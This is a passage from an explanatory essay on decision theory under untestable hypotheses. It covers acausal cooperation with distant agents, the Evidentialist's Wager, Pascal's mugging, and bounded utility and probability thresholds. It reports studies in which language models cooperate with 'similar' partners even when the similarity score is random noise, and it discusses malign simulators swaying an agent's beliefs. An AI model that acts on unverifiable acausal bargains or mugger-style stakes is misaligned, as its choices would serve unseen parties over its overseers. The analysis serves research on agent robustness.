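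Another commenter answers that every decision theory needs beliefs. Beliefs that come from a malign program would look to the agent like any others. It might expect most of its options to end in disaster, with no sign that simulators are behind this, and it can't refuse to listen to a simulator it hasn't recognized. Refusing also deters only simulators who want to influence the agent and who predict its policy correctly. Those who run simulations for research or entertainment would continue anyway.

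## Correlation with agents never observed

In Greene's example, Margaret treated her own decision as evidence about what the other Margarets would decide, although she could not influence them. This is *acausal reasoning*, which means taking into account what one's choice implies about the choices of other agents whom one cannot causally affect. An agent can reason this way without suspecting that it lives in a simulation. If there are enough of these other agents, even a very weak implication can outweigh everything the agent can see, and the agent will never learn whether the implication held.

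### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each starts with 1, and a player who cooperates pays 1 to give the other 2. Your opponent is an exact copy of you in an identical room, and you care only about your own payoff:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

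You get 1 more by defecting, whatever the copy does. But the copy thinks exactly as you do, so it will almost certainly make the same choice, and two cooperators do better than two defectors.

The two decision theories from Margaret's case, causal and evidential, both recommend the act with the highest expected value, but they use different probabilities to calculate it:

causal expected value of *A* = Σ P(*A* ⇒ *O*) × V(*O*)

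evidential expected value of *A* = Σ P(*O* | *A*) × V(*O*)

Each sum runs over the possible outcomes *O*, and V(*O*) is the value of *O*. P(*A* ⇒ *O*) is the probability that *O* would happen if the agent were to do *A*. P(*O* | *A*) is the conditional probability of *O* given that the agent does *A*, so it also reflects things the act indicates but does not cause.

A causal decision theorist assigns the same probability, *q*, to the copy cooperating whether she cooperates or defects, because her choice doesn't cause the copy's. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* and defecting 2*q* + 1, so she defects. An evidential decision theorist who is 99% sure that the two choices will match values cooperating at 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and defecting at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, so he cooperates.

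The *shift* is the probability that the other player cooperates given that you do, minus the probability that it cooperates given that you don't. Here it is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. Cooperating directly lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the expected benefit from the copy by twice the shift, so the evidentialist is indifferent when the shift is 1/2.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes a simplified version of a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter played with twenty friends and colleagues in 1983. Each player can give every other player $2 or keep $5. If all twenty give, each gets $38, and if all keep, each gets $5. Hofstadter hoped the players would see that rational people facing the same question must reach the same answer, and would therefore cooperate. He called this reasoning *superrationality*, but fourteen of the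 twenty defected.

Critics of evidential decision theory object that a correlation can be a bad guide to action. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) discusses an example in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, so someone who relied on the correlation would give up a pleasure for nothing. Evidentialists answer with what the philosopher Ellery Eells called the tickle defense. The gene leads people to smoke by producing a craving, and a person who has already noticed the craving learns nothing more about their genes by lighting a cigarette.

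Knowledge can also remove the correlation between players. Oesterheld imagines that a postal worker who predicts these games almost perfectly tells you, before you post your answer, that 18 of the 19 others will defect. Your own choice is then no longer useful evidence about theirs. You cannot get such information about agents beyond the reach of any signal, so your choice stays correlated with theirs.

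### Agents in distant parts of the universe

Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth, who can watch one another, make agreements and retaliate. He applies it to civilizations too far away for any of that. The argument needs the following:

- The universe contains a very large number of agents. Several cosmological theories imply this, and Oesterheld quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's judgment in 2003 that an infinite space was the simplest and most popular model.
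- Some of those agents reason about such choices much as you do but want different things. If your reasoning matched only that of near-copies with your own goals, there would be nobody to trade with.
- Your cooperating makes it more probable that they cooperate.
- You and they care about what happens in places you will never see, and each side can work out what the other values and promote it at a reasonable cost.

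Oesterheld's example is someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can either reduce it by one more unit or create 100 units of value for people who care about art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world full of both art and suffering, where the suffering would be easy to relieve. If each serves the other's goals, both get more of what they want. The two never meet, and the agents someone helps need not be the ones who help her.

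### A million small shifts

Suppose cooperating costs you 10, and each of a million distant agents would give you a benefit of 1 by cooperating. If your choice shifts each agent's probability of cooperating by *s*, your expected gain from cooperating is

1,000,000*s* − 10

which is zero when *s* is one in 100,000. Someone who puts the shift at one in 50,000 expects to gain 10 and cooperates. Someone who puts it at one in 200,000 expects to lose 5 and defects.

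Oesterheld denies that such arguments are usually a form of Pascal's mugging. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, you can expect about ten million more cooperators, and that result is nearly certain as long as the agents decide mostly independently. This holds if you are sure of the 1%. But suppose you have 1% credence that all the shifts in the example are one in 1,000 and 99% credence that they are all zero. The average shift is again one in 100,000, so you still break even, but now you are 99% sure that cooperating is a pure loss. Adding more agents doesn't reduce this doubt, because it applies to all of them at once.

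The example also leaves out the distant agents who share your goals. If you cooperate, they probably will too, and each of them gives up 10 that would have served those goals. With 50,000 such agents and the same shift for everyone, the break-even shift doubles to one in 50,000. With 100,000 or more, no shift is large enough, because their losses cancel the gains.

Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that when there are many agents, what you achieve in your own part of the universe hardly affects your expected utility. Cooperation raises your expected utility if the gains from agents with other values outweigh the losses from agents with your own, each weighted by how common you believe those agents to be. In one of his models, two types of agent divide resources between their own goals and the other type's, with square-root returns. As an agent's belief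 that others are of the other type falls, the percentage gain from trade falls roughly with the square of that belief. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls more slowly.

Agents who cannot communicate also have to aim at the same compromise. Treutlein proves that cooperators must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. He suggests they might converge on a standard solution from bargaining theory, but finds that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving that compromise.

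### Why no observation measures the shift

Nobody can see what the distant agents do, so you can't test the hypothesis that their choices shift with yours against the hypothesis that they don't. If both hypotheses are reasonable, your choice is prior-dominated.

Even if you could see the other players, you could not observe the shift directly. It is the difference between what they do if you cooperate and what they do if you defect, and you see only one of these. If you cooperate with a copy and it cooperates too, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you should have defected. Oesterheld concludes that superrationality itself is untestable, and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that causal and evidential decision theory are "eternally unfalsifiable".

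Repeating the game doesn't help much either. Two copies that cooperate in all of a thousand games show no statistical correlation, because neither choice ever varies. The correlation exists only in the beliefs of someone who doesn't yet know what the copies will do. Making one player cooperate in some games and defect in others would add variation, but it would break the link through shared reasoning that the shift depends on.

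A small shift would also be hard to detect. Suppose a laboratory could compare two groups of agents, one whose counterparts had freely cooperated and one whose counterparts had freely defected, and about half the agents cooperated overall. Reliably detecting a difference of one in 100,000 between the groups' cooperation rates would take about 40 billion agents in each group.

Cosmology offers indirect evidence about how many agents exist, and psychology and evolutionary theory offer some about how they might think. But we still have to assume that distant agents resemble the ones we can study, as the tram analyst had to assume something about the residents who did not answer.

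Requiring beliefs to be consistent does not determine the shift, because many different patterns of correlation are consistent. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a *dependency equilibrium*, a joint belief about all players' actions under which each player's action has the highest conditional expected utility. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is one example. More generally, Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium can also be a dependency equilibrium.

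### Agents who do the opposite

Some distant agents might be *anticorrelated* with you, so that your cooperating makes them less likely to cooperate. Suppose your cooperation raises the probability of cooperating by one in 50,000 for 600,000 of the million agents and lowers it by the same amount for the other 400,000. Your cooperation then adds 12 expected cooperators and removes 8, for a net benefit of 4, which is less than the cost of 10. If the two groups were the same size, the net benefit would be zero.

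Oesterheld doubts that there are many anticorrelated agents. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would probably raise your estimate of how many others cooperate. He also sees no reason why evolution would produce many agents who reason as we do and then reverse the conclusion.

He also makes a mathematical argument, counting each agent's choice as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The variance of the total number of cooperators cannot be negative, which limits how negative the covariances between agents can be. With *n* agents, the average covariance between two of them is at least −1/(4(*n* − 1)), so an average agent's covariances with all the others add up to at least −1/4. They can add up to as much as (*n* − 1)/4, or about 250,000 for a million agents.

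This makes it unlikely that an average agent's cooperation does much harm, but it doesn't show that cooperating does any good. If there are two camps of equal size, and members always agree with their own camp and do the opposite of the other, each agent's covariances with the others add up to −1/4, so the effects almost cancel. If the camps are unequal, the larger one benefits from cooperating and the smaller one loses, and you can't check which camp you are in. Oesterheld himself says the argument's strength depends on one's prior over covariances.

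### The Evidentialist's Wager

A convinced causal decision theorist could ignore all this, but MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is only fairly confident in causal decision theory cannot. Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem, the best-known case on which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. You can take only Box B, or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put ten doses in B if she predicted that you would take only B, and otherwise left it empty.

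The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so a causal decision theorist takes both and expects to save one more life than by taking only B. An evidentialist expects to save 9.9 lives by taking only B and 1.1 by taking both. The causal stakes are therefore 1 life and the evidential stakes are 8.8 lives.

Suppose you give evidential decision theory 1% credence and causal decision theory 99%, and you weight each theory's stakes by your credence in it. Taking both boxes scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and taking only B scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, so you take both.

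Suppose other people will face similar problems, and each is one percentage point more likely to take only B if you do. Each of them then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes. They add nothing to the causal stakes, because your choice has no effect on them. With 1,025 such people, the evidential stakes reach 99 lives, 1% of which is 0.99, the break-even point. MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative, since by one of Bostrom's estimates the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

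The break-even credence in evidential decision theory falls as the number of correlated people rises. With a billion people correlated at the same level, it is about one in 88 million. Few people could defend a lower credence. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favored taking one. No experiment can settle which decision theory is right, so a person's credence depends on how convincing they find the philosophical arguments.

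### Whether to hedge between theories

The Wager assumes that someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct should hedge, giving weight to a theory she thinks is probably false if its stakes are high enough. MacAskill and colleagues support this with examples. In one, an opaque box may contain a million doses of a cure, and a transparent box contains a stick of gum. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes for the sake of the gum. Most people would leave the gum, and hedging explains why even someone who leans toward causal decision theory might do so. Such intuitions are weak evidence, though, because people who leave the gum may be reasoning as evidentialists rather than hedging.

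In another example, a $5 book from the year 10,000 proves which theory is correct. Under each theory, you should not buy it, because you could follow that theory without it and save the money. Refusing seems reckless when lives are at stake, so there must be some sense in which you ought to take your uncertainty about the theories into account.

However, if one should be uncertain about decision theories, one should presumably also be uncertain about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. One alternative to hedging is to follow whichever theory one finds most probable. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. They therefore conclude only that *if* one ought to hedge, one should generally do what evidential decision theory recommends.

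### Comparing stakes across theories

The Wager's claim that 99 evidential lives outweigh one causal life requires a common scale. Moral philosophers have struggled to find one for rival moral theories, which differ on what is valuable. MacAskill and colleagues point out that decision theories don't differ on this. An altruist values saving a life the same amount whichever decision theory is correct, so V(*O*) is the same in both formulas and only the probabilities differ.

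One could object that this scale favors evidential decision theory from the start. Philosophers have made a similar complaint about comparing total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism. If both theories assign the same value to a change in a world with one inhabitant, then in a world of *n* people the total view gives *n* times as much weight to an extra unit of welfare for everyone, so it dominates almost every decision.

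MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which the causal stakes are higher than the evidential stakes. Box A contains $10,000 for a good charity, Box B may contain $20,000, and the predictor is again 99% reliable. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as you do, and gives to an "anti-charity" that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. The causal stakes are $10,000. Without the twin, the evidential stakes would be $19,800 − $10,200 = $9,600, but the twin's donation offsets half of yours, which reduces them to $4,800.

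This shows that the scale does not guarantee the result. But MacAskill and colleagues also consider such cases "few and far between", because anyone correlated with one person is probably correlated with very many. So evidential decision theory still dominates in practice, because of a belief about agents nobody has observed. The shared scale seems sound for an altruist whose values are settled. It supports the Wager much less for someone who cares only about her own life, because the distant agents then add nothing to the stakes.

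### Infinitely many agents

If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many exact copies of you in the same situation. The total number of doses is then infinite whether each copy gets ten doses or one, so even an evidentialist seems to have no reason to prefer taking one box.

MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by comparing the acts within larger and larger regions centered on the agent. Under the principle *Expected Catching Up*, one act is better than another if it has the higher expected value in every region above some size. The evidential stakes grow without limit as the region grows, while the causal stakes stay at one life. So for any positive credence in evidential decision theory, taking only B has the higher expected value in every large enough region. The size of that credence then doesn't matter unless it is zero, as in Pascal's wager.

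Oddly, the principle would switch to favoring taking both boxes if people were moved so that everyone whom anticorrelated agents save was closer to you than anyone whom correlated agents save, even if everyone's welfare stayed the same. This conflicts with the plausible idea, called *Pareto*, that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people with the same levels of welfare. But anyone who keeps Pareto, along with some other plausible assumptions, has to accept that many infinite worlds cannot be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that people who want to avoid widespread incomparability will probably endorse a view that supports the Wager. Even on such a view, the right act depends on how correlated and anticorrelated agents are arranged in space, which no one can observe.

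### How a causal decision theorist can reply

To resist the Wager, a causal decision theorist has to reject hedging, reduce her credence in evidential decision theory, or dispute the correlations. Objecting that her choice makes no difference to the distant patients is not enough, because the Wager already leaves them out of the causal stakes.

If she rejects hedging, she can say that a false theory's expected values, however large, give her no reason to act. This is consistent, but it commits her to indifference between taking both boxes and taking only Box B when Box A is empty and B may contain a million dollars. Causal decision theory rates these choices equally, while evidential decision theory strongly favors taking only B, so leaving the empty box would seem to be a precaution with no downside.

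New arguments could reduce her credence in evidential decision theory. Vassend offers one that does not involve Newcomb's problem. He argues that it is sometimes clearly best to do something that will not influence the outcome one wants, and that evidential decision theory cannot model this. If his argument lowered someone's credence in the theory from 10% to 0.1%, a little over a hundred times as many correlated agents would restore the Wager. Such arguments therefore protect her from the Wager only if her credence falls as fast as the number of agents rises. The general problem of fanaticism is whether to act on tiny credences whenever the stakes are large enough.

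Disputing the correlations seems more promising. Oesterheld accepts that acting for a particular reason tells you nothing about agents who don't care about that reason. Someone who takes only B as a hedge therefore gets evidence mainly about other people who hedge in the same way, not about everyone who faces the boxes. That group could still be enormous in a large universe, but its size is even harder to estimate.

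Causal decision theory also allows some cooperation with copies. If you learn today that someone will copy you tonight, you have a causal reason to commit now to cooperating tomorrow, because the copies will inherit the commitment. Oesterheld notes that under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, such copying happens all the time. But a commitment made today cannot affect distant agents who do not descend from you.

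### Language models and similar partners

Many AI agents run on the same language model, so an agent could realistically face a near-copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. In 2025, Oesterheld and other researchers published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems to test which decision theory a model leans toward. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues credit that work with being the first to show that more capable models tend to favor evidential decision theory. Anthropic reported the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

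Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a dilemma rather than answer questions about one. The game was a single-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. They told each model to maximize its own points and said that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage "similar" to the model's, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten decisions from each model at each similarity level. They chose the models partly to limit costs.

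When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the scores, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other agent.
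- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all at 100%.
- GPT-4o chose largely at random, and cooperated only slightly more often as the score rose.

The models' written reasoning suggests they cooperated out of self-interest. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses, while appeals to the players' joint welfare stayed rare.

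The models also responded to payoffs roughly as the break-even shift predicts. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the break-even shift at 1/2, and it did not qualitatively change the models' choices. Raising the benefit of the other player's cooperation from 2 to 5 or 9 lowers the break-even shift to 1/5 or 1/9, and three of the five models in this test then almost always cooperated once the score reached 10–30%.

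However, many models did not check whether the score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Three of the original nine models also cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable.

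The results also depended on where the similarity score came from. When the researchers measured how often two models gave the same answers on a very hard exam, the scores were low and the models nearly always defected, earning 1.02 points on average. When each model judged the similarity itself from the other's answers and reasoning on that exam, the scores were higher and the models averaged 1.62 points. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point and mutual cooperation gives 2, so the higher scores helped the models in this game, although those scores were a poor guide to how often the models actually agreed.

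A designer can check whether the score predicts what partners like these do, and stop using it if it doesn't. The experiments do not show how a model would treat partners it can never observe. Their scores changed in steps of ten percentage points, while the example with a million agents depends on a shift of one in 100,000. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in a three-player game, although the break-even shift there is again 1/2, so adding partners does not necessarily make these models more willing to cooperate. A model that cooperates based on coin tosses might also accept an unsupported claim that distant agents reason as it does, and it could never observe those agents to discover the mistake.

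## Capping utilities, ignoring small probabilities and excluding hypotheses

An agent that multiplies probabilities by utilities can be swayed by a claim it cannot check if the claimed stakes are large enough. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s that many levels high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, yet a short program can compute it. Under the universal prior, a hypothesis loses probability only for the length of its program, so the probability of the threat falls by much less than the number of victims raises the stakes.

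Most people would ignore the stranger. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that calculates the expected utility and acts on it, because nothing in its code would make it reject a silly answer. The agent can't observe the victims, so it could never find out whether paying had saved them. The chance that paying might kill them instead would cancel out the chance of saving them only if the two probabilities matched almost exactly, and the stranger's words make one slightly higher than the other.

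In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Bostrom retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, and hands over the wallet. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky answered that he would give such a promise a probability below one in a quintillion, which is low enough to refuse. In his view, the real problem arises with numbers like a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The universal prior could offset a number that large only if the shortest program for the stranger's story were around 10¹⁰⁰ bits long.

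### Expected utilities that do not converge

The agent doesn't have to meet a mugger for this to happen, because the universal prior already includes every story like the mugger's. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved that the expected utility of any action is an infinite sum that does not converge. The proof applies to an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and has a computable utility function with no upper or lower limit.

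The proof lists all programs in order and defines *B*(*n*) as the largest number that any of the first *n* programs outputs. *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Each record-setting program can be turned into an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then delivers a utility, positive or negative, with a magnitude of at least *B*(*n*). The probabilities of these environments shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some computable rate. The magnitude of the utility therefore exceeds one divided by the probability infinitely often, so the expected utility sum has infinitely many terms of magnitude at least 1 and cannot converge.

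De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that keep interacting with their environment. If utility has no upper limit, every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between policies. Experience doesn't help, since the proof uses only environments that fit all the data to date. De Blanc suggests making the utility function depend on something other than the agent's perceptions, making it uncomputable, or having the agent consider fewer hypotheses. He thinks the simplest solution is to bound utility, which guarantees that expected utility converges.

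Convergence alone does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter describe a utility function under which an agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. They rule this out by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to it.

### Bounded utility

A designer who caps utility at *M* replaces every larger utility with *M*. In the choice between *a* and *b*, where *a* yields 10 if T is true and *b* yields 1,000 if U is true, the break-even credence in U becomes

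10 / (10 + *M*)

for any cap between 10 and 1,000. A cap of 100 raises it from 0.99% to 9.1%, so an agent with a credence of 2% switches from *b* to *a*. It also stays at 9.1% however much anyone promises. (To deal with threats, the designer needs a lower limit too.)

The designer has no evidence for where to put the cap. At a credence of 2%, the agent chooses *a* if the cap is below 490 and *b* if it is above. Two designers who set their caps at 400 and 600 will therefore build agents that choose differently, and neither designer will ever have grounds to correct the other.

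A hard cap also makes the agent indifferent to improvements beyond it. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) considers a cap set at the value of a trillion long, happy lives. An agent with this cap would see no reason to prefer a still better world, and Tarsney does not find that at all plausible.

Most proposals therefore use a curve that approaches the limit without reaching it. Suppose the utility of a total value *x* is 100*x*/(*x* + 100). The break-even credence then depends on how much value the world contains already:

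| Value already in the world | Break-even credence in U |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% |

An agent with 2% credence chooses *a* in the first case and *b* in the others. If the world is already good enough, the bound gives almost no protection, because it shrinks the value of *a*'s modest gain nearly as much as the value of *b*'s large gain. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* objects that an agent with bounded utility would have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today, since how well Egyptians lived affects the total value.

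An exponential utility curve avoids this problem. If the utility of *x* is 100(1 − *e*^(−*x*/100)), adding a fixed amount of value to the world shrinks all differences in utility by the same factor, so the agent's choices do not change. Utility also cannot exceed 100, which protects the agent from bribes. But the function has no lower limit, and a loss of 1,000 has a utility of about −2.2 million, so the agent would be extremely easy to threaten.

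As the dogmatic prior shows, a bound on utility is no help against a threat that the agent finds probable.

### A penalty for leverage

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior instead of the utilities. The more people an agent could affect if a hypothesis were true, the less probable the hypothesis should be. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty* and combines it with the usual penalty for length:

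prior ∝ 2⁻ᴷ / *N*

Here *K* is the length of the program in bits and *N* is the number of people whose fate depends on the agent. Hanson argues that only a few people out of *N* can decide what happens to all the others, so the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is roughly proportional to 1/*N*.

Suppose that under U, act *b* gives one unit of utility to each of 1,000 people, while act *a* benefits only one person. The penalty reduces a 2% credence in U to about 0.002%, so the expected utility of *b* falls from 20 to 0.02. If *b* instead gave one unit to each of a million people under U, it would still be worth 0.02, because *N*, the number of people who benefit, cancels. The penalty for length is still necessary because without it, separate hypotheses about saving *N*, *N* + 1, *N* + 2 people and so on would each add one expected life, and the sum would again fail to converge.

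A penalty that counts people doesn't stop Bostrom's mugger, because he offers everything to Pascal himself. To stop him, the penalty would have to count days of life, or perhaps events of any kind. Yudkowsky mentions a version that counts the nodes in a causal network.

Yudkowsky mainly worries that the penalty can make an agent ignore overwhelming evidence. In his story, a stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. When the victim refuses, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky and passers-by scream. The victim still refuses, because a prior of one in a googolplex takes about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to overcome. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could provide a likelihood ratio of at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶, which is far too little. A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data.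 The victim rejects those too, because if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, which would give people alive today too much leverage.

The problem disappears for smaller numbers. Yudkowsky supposes that 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life depend on the roughly hundred billion humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those humans would then be about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and looking around the room provides far more.

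Even with a googolplex lives at stake, the gap in the sky can lead the agent to pay the stranger while it remains practically certain that he is lying. Suppose the gap is a billion times more probable if he is honest. The probability that he will save *N* people then rises from 1/*N* to a billion divided by *N*, so paying him saves a billion lives in expectation, whatever *N* is.

Yudkowsky found this suspicious. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been a mistake and think again, which is not what Bayes' rule prescribes. He had no exact rule for when an AI should do the same, and described the problem as "wide-open". His remedy also works only if something surprising happens. An untestable hypothesis never produces such a surprise, so the agent keeps whatever penalty its designer chose.

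### Ignoring small probabilities

The idea of treating very small probabilities as zero goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended modern versions. In the simplest one, the agent picks a threshold *t*, treats every probability below *t* as zero, and maximizes expected utility using the remaining probabilities.

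With a threshold of 1%, an agent that gives U a probability of 0.5% chooses *a* however high the stakes are. Without the threshold, it would switch to *b* once the stakes under U passed 1,990. The threshold doesn't change the choices of an agent that gives U a probability of 2%, so the rule protects agents only from hypotheses they already find very unlikely.

Smith argues that no real agent can work out probabilities with perfect precision, so any usable rule has to tolerate small errors, including errors around zero. This would let an agent ignore probabilities below some threshold *t*. Wilkinson replies that the threshold would need the same tolerance, so the agent may also ignore probabilities below 2*t*, then 3*t*, and eventually all of them. He adds that Smith's preferred version puts the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever the number of outcomes is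 finite. That version deals with certain infinite gambles but doesn't make the mugger's offer any less attractive.

Monton argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for long shots to average out. Wilkinson grants that this is plausible when only the agent's own life is at stake. He finds it less convincing in ethics, where the results depend on the choices of a great many people and long shots sometimes succeed.

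An agent that ignores probabilities below 1% treats 0.99% and 1.01% very differently. A worse problem is that whether a possibility falls below the threshold depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the agent gives U 2% and then notices that U could be true in four equally likely ways, each with a different kind of simulator. Each version has a probability of 0.5%, so the agent now ignores them all, although it has learned nothing about whether U is true. With fine enough divisions, it would ignore everything. For example, it would ignore every possible order of a shuffled deck of cards, because each has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, even though one of them must come up.

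Tarsney reviews some ways to repair the rule of ignoring small probabilities. The agent could ignore only outcomes that are many times less probable than the most likely one, or ignore the least probable outcomes up to a fixed total probability. Both rules still depend on how the agent divides the possibilities. *Tail discounting* avoids this by ranking the possible results of each act from worst to best and ignoring a small share of the probability, say 0.01%, at each end.

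Tail discounting doesn't affect how an agent values small changes in moderate probabilities. Suppose an act would lower the chance of human extinction from 50% to 49.9999%. Neither survival nor extinction is improbable enough to be ignored, so the agent will give up as much for that reduction as it would have without the rule. In Tarsney's view, nearly all practical cases are like this, including voting, where each candidate usually has a fair chance of winning and one vote changes that chance very slightly.

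Ignored risks can also add up. An agent that accepts a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe 10,000 times, treating it as zero each time, has a 63% chance of causing the catastrophe.

### Excluding a class of hypotheses

A designer can also delete a class of hypotheses from the prior, however probable they are. If the class has a total probability of *e*, each remaining hypothesis *h* gets a new prior of

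p(*h*) / (1 − *e*)

With U deleted, T has a probability of 100% and the agent chooses *a* at any stakes.

Vanessa Kosoy has suggested an "atheist prior", which contains no hypotheses in which someone is simulating the agent. Such a prior may be hard to write down, because the simulators in the malign-prior argument evolve inside a simple universe, and someone reading that universe's program would find no mention of them. The designer could avoid this problem by allowing only a family of hypotheses too limited to describe a universe with simulators, but that family might not be able to describe our universe either.

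Even if it worked, exclusion would not let the designer avoid choosing a prior. An agent without U in its prior acts exactly like an agent that is certain U is false, so the designer has set *u* to zero. They can calculate the expected loss from their own estimate of U's probability. If they think U has a 2% chance of being true, *b* is worth 20 and *a* is worth 9.8, so they expect to lose 10.2 by building an agent that always chooses *a*. If they give U a 20% chance, they expect to lose 192.

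Excluding U doesn't make the agent's predictions worse, because T predicts everything that U does. Predictions might get worse if the agent also excluded testable hypotheses. For example, if simulators put a message in the sky, an agent that could not consider simulators at all would have to explain it as a hoax or a hallucination.

The designer could get the same behavior by leaving the agent's credence in U alone and giving *a* and *b* the same utility if U is true. Only the product of probability and stakes affects the choice, so nobody could tell from the agent's choices whether it disbelieved in simulators or did not care what they did. Changing the utilities is often easier to defend than changing the credence. A company that builds an agent to manage a power grid can reasonably say that the agent should not work for rewards in another universe without having to be certain that no such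 universe exists.

In Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an agent makes decisions by considering the worst case over a set of beliefs. The theory changes the form of the hypotheses instead of deleting some of them. A physicalist hypothesis describes a universe and the computations in it. The agent exists wherever the universe runs the agent's program, so the hypothesis does not need the pointer that AIXI's hypotheses need.

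In the earlier comparison of program lengths, the pointers took 400 bits for the ordinary world and 390 for the simulation. Without the pointers, both programs are 800 bits long, and the odds, which were 1,024 to 1 in favor of the simulation, become even. If the simulators' universe has different physics, the simulation's program also has to include those extra laws, and it no longer has a shorter pointer to offset them.

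This change is better motivated than the atheist prior, because it is based on the agent being part of its own world, which has nothing to do with simulators. But it corrects only one bias. It doesn't affect Bostrom's simulation argument, because a universe that simulates the agent still runs the agent's program.

### What it costs to reject fanaticism

The leverage penalty and exclusion lower the probability of high-stakes hypotheses. Using a cap or threshold instead leaves those probabilities unchanged and means rejecting *fanaticism*, the principle that for any modest good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest good for sure. Several philosophers have argued that fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks.

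In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by another 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

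We can respond to this result in three ways. We can accept the final ticket, which makes our theory *reckless*. We can hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny cut in the probability of winning it, which makes our theory *timid*. Or we can deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find all three implausible. When agents maximize expected value, a theory is timid exactly when value has an upper limit.

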